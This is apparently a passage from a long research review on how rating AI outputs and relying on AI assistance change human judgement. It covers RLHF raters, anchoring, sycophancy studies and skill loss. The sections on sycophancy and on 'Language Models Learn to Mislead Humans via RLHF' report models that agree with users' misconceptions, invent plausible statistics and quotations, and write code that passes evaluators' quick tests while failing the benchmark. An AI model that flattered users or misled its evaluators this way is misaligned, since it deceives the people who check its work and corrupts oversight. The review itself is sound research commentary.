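Treiman and colleagues interpret the return session as evidence of habit. Ho says in Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, "The shift was habitual." This is reasonable in the everyday sense of "habit", because people continued the behaviour after their reason for it had gone.

Psychologists often use a narrower definition of habit, in which a familiar situation triggers a response even when the person no longer wants the result. A standard test is to make the result worthless and see whether the person carries on. The return session did this only partly, because rejecting a $2 offer no longer taught an AI but still punished an unfair proposer. That is presumably why people in the control group rejected some offers too. Five minutes and 24 choices are also very little practice for forming a habit in this sense.

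At least four other explanations would produce the same stricter play:

| Explanation | What the former trainer is doing | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Rejecting low offers because the game looks familiar | Changing the look of the game, which should weaken the effect |
| Consistency | Remembering earlier choices and sticking to them | Asking people what they chose before; the effect should be stronger in those who remember |
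| Changed view | Acting on a new belief about what is fair | Letting people make offers themselves, which should also become fairer |
| Disbelief or inattention | Still assuming that the choices train an AI | Asking people what they think their choices are for |
| Guessing what is wanted | Rejecting offers because the researchers seemed to approve | Having a different research team run the second session as an unrelated study |

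The explanations can also work together. A person might reject a $3 offer in the first session in order to teach the AI, conclude afterwards that they care about fairness, and then act on that belief. This would resemble the finding that people come to value an option more after they have chosen it.

The first batch of labels would be stricter whatever the cause, but the cause would matter more to a developer when raters moved to other work. A rater whose view of a good answer had changed would apply that view to the next project, whereas a habit tied to one company's rating screen might disappear when the screen changed. If raters were only trying to be consistent, hiding their earlier labels might be enough to stop them from following their old standard.

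### How far a money game resembles rating

The ultimatum game experiments support the claim that judging can change the judge's standard, but participants became stricter rather than quicker to approve. The game also can't show whether people start approving quickly to save effort, because participants could see at a glance whether an offer was fair and accepted or rejected it by pressing one of two keys. Checking a chatbot's legal argument can take much longer than approving it.

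In the first session, the trainers became stricter because they knew, or believed, that an AI would learn from their choices. They hadn't yet encountered an AI that had learned from them. The experiments therefore don't test what most concerns people about RLHF, which is whether reading thousands of answers from a model gradually changes someone's taste, or whether a model trained on a person's labels pulls that person further in the same direction.

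Raters also have less freedom than the trainers in the game, who decided for themselves what the AI should learn. Companies give raters guidelines on which answers to reward, and may use quality checks to penalise those who depart from them. The result most plausibly carries over to judgements that the guidelines leave open, such as how much flattery is too much. A rater might mark flattery harshly because they don't want a chatbot to learn it, and then find that it bothers them more in ordinary conversation.

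A contractor may also make thousands of comparisons over several months, which would give a real habit far more time to form than a five-minute game does. Or the effect could fade, if people are strict in the game because teaching an AI is new to them. A more direct test would randomly assign new raters to be told either that their labels would train a model or that researchers would use them only for a report. Some weeks after the project ended, the researchers could ask both groups to judge a new set of answers.

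### Errors that remain after a biased AI has gone

Accepting an AI's suggestions can also have effects that last after the suggestions stop. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified simulated tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each sample was a grid of dark and light cells. In one version of the instructions, samples with more dark cells were positive and those with more light cells were negative. The other version reversed the rule. Everyone practised the rule before starting.

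For some participants, a label above each sample showed the verdict of a supposed AI. The verdict was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for every other type. In the first experiment, people who saw the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for people who worked alone.

In two further experiments, the researchers then removed the AI. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with medical students, who might be expected to take more care over a diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the share of samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells that people classified in the direction of the AI's error. These samples have no correct answer, and the AI had never labelled them.

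| Participants | Error rate with the AI | Error rate after the AI had gone | Error rate of people with no AI so far | Ambiguous samples: after the AI, and with no AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people online | 35% | 18% | 5% | 58%, 43% |
| 197 people online | 37% | 33% | 7% | 74%, 53% |
| 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% | 76%, 39% |

After people stopped using the AI, their errors fell but stayed well above those of the comparison groups. A little under half of the extra errors remained in the first of these experiments, and about three-quarters or more in the other two. People made almost no errors on the samples that the AI had classified correctly, so the lasting effect was specific to its mistake. The medical students who had used the AI were slightly more accurate on the other clear samples than the comparison group, with error rates of roughly 0% and 2% respectively.

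Individual error rates varied widely around the averages. In the second online group, the average error rate after the AI was removed was 33%. If everyone had had the same one-in-three chance of getting each of the ten samples wrong, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 38 points, so some people must have repeated the AI's error most of the time while others rarely did.

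Noticing that the AI made mistakes didn't reliably protect people. In that same experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its advice. Doing the task alone first didn't help either. Participants who began without the AI misclassified 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once they saw its advice, the same rate as those who had used it from the start. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduce the effect but don't remove it.

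Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped looking closely at the samples while they had the AI's advice and needed time to start again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the advice, such as treating a 40/60 sample as positive. If they were only slow to readjust, their errors should have fallen steadily as they worked alone, but in the second online group errors did not fall significantly between the first and second halves of the unassisted phase. The way people classified the ambiguous samples also suggests that they had learned a rule, because there was no advice on those samples for them to remember.

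People can learn a rule from an AI even when they are paying attention. The medical students received no feedback on their answers, so a sensible student could have supposed that the AI knew something the simple instructions had left out. That student would have changed their view more than formed a habit. Something similar could happen to a rater who reads an AI judge's marks for a few weeks and then marks alone. The rater might even find the new rule harder to notice, because there are no cells to count.

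Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one and had only 25 to 40 samples. Neither they nor the team who tested the medical students retested people on a later day, so it is unclear whether the copied errors last as long as the stricter play in the ultimatum game.

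## Experiments on what AI output does to a rater's judgement

A rater can start approving worse answers even if their standard stays the same, because the answers can become harder to judge. Since 2023, researchers have tested how people's verdicts depend on an answer's tone, whether it agrees with the person who asked, how the model that wrote it was trained, and whether an AI's suggested verdict appears beside it. The participants in these studies did not go on to work alone, unlike the people who copied an AI's errors when classifying tissue samples, so the results only concern judgement during the task.

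### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) first examines what a single overall score captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

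The researchers then used hidden instructions to make five language models write either cautiously or authoritatively. They compared crowdworkers' reports of factual errors with their own careful checks of about 60 answers in each style. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
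| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more confident in tone, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in authoritative ones they reported only about a tenth as many.

The researchers' percentages probably rest on only 6 to 14 wrong answers per style, so the true error rate may not have risen with confidence. The researchers had also designed the experiment and may have looked harder for errors where they expected them. The crowdworkers' percentages are more precise because they cover about 300 answers per style.

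The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, so few of them can have looked up every claim.

Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also influenced their judgements of specific faults. Sometimes the researchers showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say that it contained factual errors and contradicted itself. Neither of those faults depends on the prompt. Raters who use a rubric with several criteria may therefore not judge each criterion independently.

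Answers that people found more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (correlation 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. RLHF may therefore increase assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

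### Answers that agree with a mistaken user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters would prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they imagined a user who stated it and asked for a comment. An AI model wrote replies that agreed with the user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

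The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a reply that agreed with a user's misconception over a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each reply that agreed with a misconception to a correction that explained the error. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and may not have shared the misconceptions, so the experiment shows how well a false argument can mislead an outsider, not how much people like hearing that they are right.

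The test was deliberately hard, because the agreeing replies had already been selected as the best of thousands of attempts. In ordinary training, the two answers in a comparison usually come from similar models without such selection. But optimisation also searches for answers that score highly. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies to the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose.

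They also looked for this preference in real training data. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

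Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often right, since a good answer should agree with a user who is correct. They had an AI model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases.

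| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

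Excluding comparisons where both answers agreed with the user equally, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. They also favoured agreement where the user's factual claim was valid, by about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally prefer agreement.

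Optimisation can amplify even a weak preference. If a reward model learned a 59% preference for agreement itself, ideal optimisation with β at 0.2, as in the earlier examples, would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about six. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that labels which rightly reward agreement with valid claims may still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

Users in Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own prompts, so the 23-point gap there fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour replies matching their own mistakes. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

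Excessive agreement has sources other than human taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect arises during use, regardless of what the model's raters preferred.

### Training against imperfect judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's output before and after it was trained. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check people's judgements.

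The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about passages. Ten students experienced in Python judged programs. The Upwork evaluators had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

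The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had usually run only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

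| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 points |

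Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were correct barely more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than a coin toss.

A false positive here is a wrong answer that an evaluator approves. In the first row, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise. False positives are especially harmful in RLHF because each one rewards a wrong answer and the rising approval rate looks like progress.

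Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. On the passage questions, they rated more wrong answers at 100% after training. On programming, the increase was mostly in ratings of 75%, and the researchers suspect that the students knew the problems were too hard for anyone to be certain. The bonus scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, so the ratings aren't reliable probabilities.

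Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, but the programming result involved only ten people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

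The trained model's wrong answers were harder to fault. Earlier versions often contradicted themselves or offered irrelevant evidence, while the trained model argued consistently and invented plausible statistics and quotations. Its programs were also more convoluted, which led students to rely on a few quick tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a student tried.

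Wen and colleagues attribute the rise in false positives to flaws in the training reward. To test this, they retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers. On 160 questions randomly chosen from the 250 in each task, the models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less than under the original rewards. Wrong answers therefore become more convincing when they can earn as much reward as right ones, not as an automatic result of optimisation.

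### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They examined the published code and found that neither of the reward models used for questions about a passage was given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this was too little to determine the right answer in 86–88% of cases. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that hasn't seen enough text to determine the answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

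The researchers then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original pattern seems to depend partly on the older model or the prompts.

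Wen and colleagues replied in a LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say many companies still have to shorten texts to save computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from one reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read a long source, and that they never rewarded or asked for deception.

The critics make the stronger case about how common the problem is. The original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the model received so little of each passage. A developer who noticed this would fix it. But the reply is right that raters often can't see or check everything an answer depends on, and the experiment recreated that situation, intentionally or not.

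The critique leaves the human results largely intact. People approved many more wrong answers from the models, whatever made the models persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran only the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not hire new evaluators. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

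No one seems to have published a repeat of the human study with current models. The passage questions would now be too easy, since GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 92–95% of them correctly when Chandna and colleagues gave it the full text. A new study would need tasks that today's models still get wrong, and raters would probably find the answers to those even harder to check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, up 48% from before. In a simulated marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. Wen and colleagues would predict that satisfaction and misleading language rise together, but the ratings don't show whether the evaluators could have spotted the misleading language.

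### Suggested labels

Sometimes a rater sees a proposed verdict before giving their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. In the main task, people read what New Yorkers had said about vaccines and their experience of the pandemic, and decided which of 20 themes applied, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of 200 quotes.

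A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one as options already highlighted on the form.

People took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. Those who saw them also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, so they weren't necessarily slower at labelling. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

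Of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, a majority of annotators applied 40% without help and 81–87% with suggestions, depending on the format. The share that all five annotators applied was 8% without help and 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. In the control group, the majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, compared with 19 in the group that saw suggestions as text.

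Schroeder and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring. Some of the shift may have been useful, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they would have overlooked among 20. The task had no independent correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse.

But the labels could no longer serve as an independent test of GPT-4. Researchers often score a model with F1, a measure that is 1 when the model's labels match the reference labels exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a single theme, it is twice the number of quotes that both mark, divided by the total number of marks each made:

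$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{marked by both}}{\text{marked by the model} + \text{marked by people}}$$

Suppose a model applies a theme to 20 quotes, people working alone also apply it to 20, and they agree on 9. The model's score is 18/40, or 0.45. If the people see the model's suggestions first, they might mark 16 of the model's 20 quotes and 4 others. The score rises to 32/40, or 0.80, although the model's output is the same.

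In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions. The two models' labels matched each other (0.62) better than either matched those of people working alone, so labels influenced by one model would probably raise the other's score too.

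Anchoring also inflates inter-rater agreement. Five people who follow the same suggestion will agree more than five people who decide independently, and a company that uses agreement as a quality check might mistake this for an improvement in quality.

The effort of disagreeing also affects raters' judgement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI labels on tables of emissions data. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong corrected fewer labels than the others. They missed more errors, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct labels. A rating form that requires a written reason only for low marks might likewise discourage raters from giving them.

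### Misled by one answer or changed by many

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers harder to judge. They describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but nothing suggests that the evaluators themselves became worse judges. The same people judged answers from the model before and after RLHF. If reading persuasive arguments had made them more trusting in general, they would have made more mistakes on both sets of answers, and most of that effect would not have shown up in the comparison.

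The training loop can go wrong even if raters' judgement stays the same. If raters approve answers with invented statistics because they can't check them, the next model learns to invent more, and the same raters approve those answers too.

Having raters repeat old comparisons to detect drift wouldn't reveal this problem, because raters who are merely being misled will judge the old pairs as before while making more mistakes on the new model's answers. To catch those mistakes, the developer needs to test raters on answers from the latest model, using ones whose errors are already known, such as programs checked against a full set of hidden tests.

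Testing for a lasting habit would require a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign raters to spend several weeks judging answers from either a persuasive model or a plainer one, then give both groups the same new answers with known errors. If the raters who had judged the persuasive model approved more of the wrong answers, the earlier work would have changed how they judge.

The closest evidence in these studies comes from *Bias in the Loop*, where the accuracy of the first three AI labels made no difference to how people handled the next seven. This counts against a strong effect of first impressions, but ten tables in one session can't show what months of labelling would do. Raters who judge one model for months might still adopt its errors, as people did with the tissue samples, if those errors follow a consistent pattern.

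## Experiments on solving problems alone after accepting AI answers

To test whether quickly accepting AI answers makes people worse at working alone, researchers give some people an AI assistant for a while, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it.

### Fraction problems with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people each had 15 fraction problems to solve. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Both groups then worked on the last three problems without the chatbot.

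People who had started with the chatbot solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 73% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had chosen not to try, because people could skip any problem, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

This gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule cut the control group from 163 people to 122 and the chatbot group only from 191 to 185. The remaining controls were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with than the chatbot group.

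If the chatbot group had shrunk by the same proportion, it would have lost another 42 people. If those 42 solved none of the test problems, the rest solved about 74%, and the gap disappears. If they solved 30%, the rest solved about 65%, and half of the gap remains.

### Two further experiments

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the fractions experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded 41 people from each group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared before the test, as the chatbot did.

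The third experiment tested reading. People read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and answered a multiple-choice question on each pair. One group could use GPT-5 on the first five questions. Everyone answered the last three alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after the chatbot, controls | Skipped: after the chatbot, controls | Effect size |
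|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% | −0.42 |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% | −0.19 |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% | −0.42 |

For fractions, the experiment with a pretest gives the better estimate. Its gap of six percentage points over three problems means roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people. The effect size, which is the gap in solve rates divided by the standard deviation, has a confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), although the reading experiment found a clearer difference.

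Part of the gap between the groups is probably learning that the chatbot group missed, and it isn't clear that this group lost any ability. The screen showed the correct solution after every wrong answer, so people who made more mistakes while practising got more instruction. One of the three fraction test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice. The controls had tried it themselves, while many people with the chatbot had presumably copied the answer. In the experiment with a pretest, the controls solved about 76% of the easy problems at the start and 77% of the harder test problems at the end, which suggests that practice helped them.

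Reduced effort may also explain part of the gap. Skipping accounts for at most about half of it in each experiment, but people can also try less hard on the problems they do attempt. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, points out that a drop measured right after people lose access to the AI may reflect motivation or the change in conditions. Losing a page of worked solutions is also much less disruptive than losing an AI that does the work.

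Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which solves problems in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually hard. If so, the feeling might fade after an hour of ordinary work, or it might grow with each use of the chatbot. A test of three problems can't show which happens. Liu and colleagues didn't bring people back days later, as Treiman and colleagues did with the ultimatum game, so their results cover only the first few minutes after people lose access to the chatbot.

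### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the experiment that included a pretest, the researchers asked people how they had mainly used the chatbot. The pretest scores in the column below are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting each group's reported change from its final score.

| Group | People | Solved in the pretest | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
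|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 (61%) | 75% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use the chatbot | 37 (12%) | 78% | 89% | not given |
| Controls | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked for answers, while people who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

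People who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than the controls, although neither group used AI. The chatbot is unlikely to have taught fractions to people who never used it, so most of their advantage must come from the kind of person who turns down an easy answer. People who ask for answers could differ just as much in the opposite way. They did about as well as everyone else on the pretest, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of willingness to work through a hard one. The researchers also asked people how they had used the chatbot after the test, when those who had given up might have described their earlier behaviour differently.

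Random assignment still supports a more limited estimate. If the chatbot made no difference to the 12% who ignored it, the other 88% must have lost about 7 points on average to produce the overall gap of 6. If it also made no difference to people who asked for hints, those who asked for answers lost about 10 points. To find out whether hints are safe, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that gives only hints.

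*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better than the controls during practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a tutor designed to support students' own work largely removed the harm. The trial is better evidence than self-reports that the form of the help matters.

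### Programmers learning a new library

The fraction problems were school arithmetic that most participants could already do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people learning something new. They paid 52 experienced programmers $150 each to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Afterwards they all took a quiz on the library without AI.

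The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the controls, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17%) and an effect size of 0.74. They weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 controls ran out of time. The median control ran into three errors while coding, compared with one for the median assistant user. Shen and Tamkin think the controls learned by fixing those errors.

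The quiz tested whether people could find faults in code, read it and explain the concepts behind it. A person supervising an AI programmer needs those skills, so the quiz didn't include writing code. The largest gap was in finding faults, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether people who are worse at solving problems are also worse at judging answers, since much of a code rater's work is finding faults. It concerns people who never learned a skill, so it doesn't show that raters who once had the skill would lose it.

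Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
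| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, these scores average about 51%, which implies that the controls averaged about 66%. Half of the assistant's users therefore did roughly as well as people with no assistant. But as with the hints, the programmers chose how to work, and the highest-scoring group had only two people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports the same association in two problem-solving studies, where people who stayed mentally involved did better alone afterwards. It also notes that the involvement may not be the cause.

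In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% of people used AI when they weren't allowed to. About 25% did so in the next pilot, despite clearer warnings. The team then moved to another recruitment platform and checked compliance from screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI during the test. Cheating could have biased their results in either direction, because it would exaggerate the harm if controls did it and hide the harm if former chatbot users did. The pilots also suggest that a company can't assume its raters work without AI just because it told them to.

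### People who follow a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people approve answers quickly. They used seven reasoning questions that tempt people into a fast, wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

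In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71% correctly when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this kind of quick approval "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people would often have chosen the tempting answer anyway. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where they consulted it and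 it was wrong. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong on their own.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident.

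In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per question lowered overall accuracy but didn't reliably change how people treated right and wrong advice. Money and feedback had more effect in the third experiment, where some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither. Because the researchers introduced both together, it isn't clear which one helped. Contractors who rate answers for language model training often don't learn whether an individual label was right, so they may be closer to the group without money or feedback, which followed wrong answers 80% of the time.

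These experiments mostly measure whether people accept the chatbot's answers while they have access to it, but the second and third also include a small test of unaided performance. Each person answered one question without the chatbot, at a random point in the session. When there were no time limits or rewards, they got 47% and 42% right, close to the 46% for people in the first experiment who never had the chatbot. The samples differ, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that having access to a chatbot worsens reasoning on the next question.

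The results also bear on whether better solvers are better judges. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. In the second, the score didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot's advice. The second measure also counts following correct advice, which is good judgement.

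### Longer studies and studies that found no harm

Most studies lasting weeks or months lack random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of records from a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests.

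Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a shift towards AI-style practice was even associated with better results when AI was banned. The paper attributes this to qualifying rounds, which screen out people who let AI replace practice and admit those who use it to practise more. If this is right, an AI company could use an expert screening test to find raters who use AI without losing their skill. The test would be less informative about whether they keep that skill after they are hired.

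*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports a study in which people checked claims over several weeks, a task closer to rating. They were more accurate while they had AI help. Their accuracy before they got help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI fell from week to week. This decline is more relevant to the worry about raters than a single test after ten minutes, although it could also reflect boredom with repeated sessions.

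*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 48% of answers were correct, but participants' confidence that they were correct was about 35 percentage points higher. The three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people joined or left between rounds, and there was no control group. People are often overconfident about hard problems even without AI, so the survey is at most weak evidence that checking answers is becoming the difficult part.

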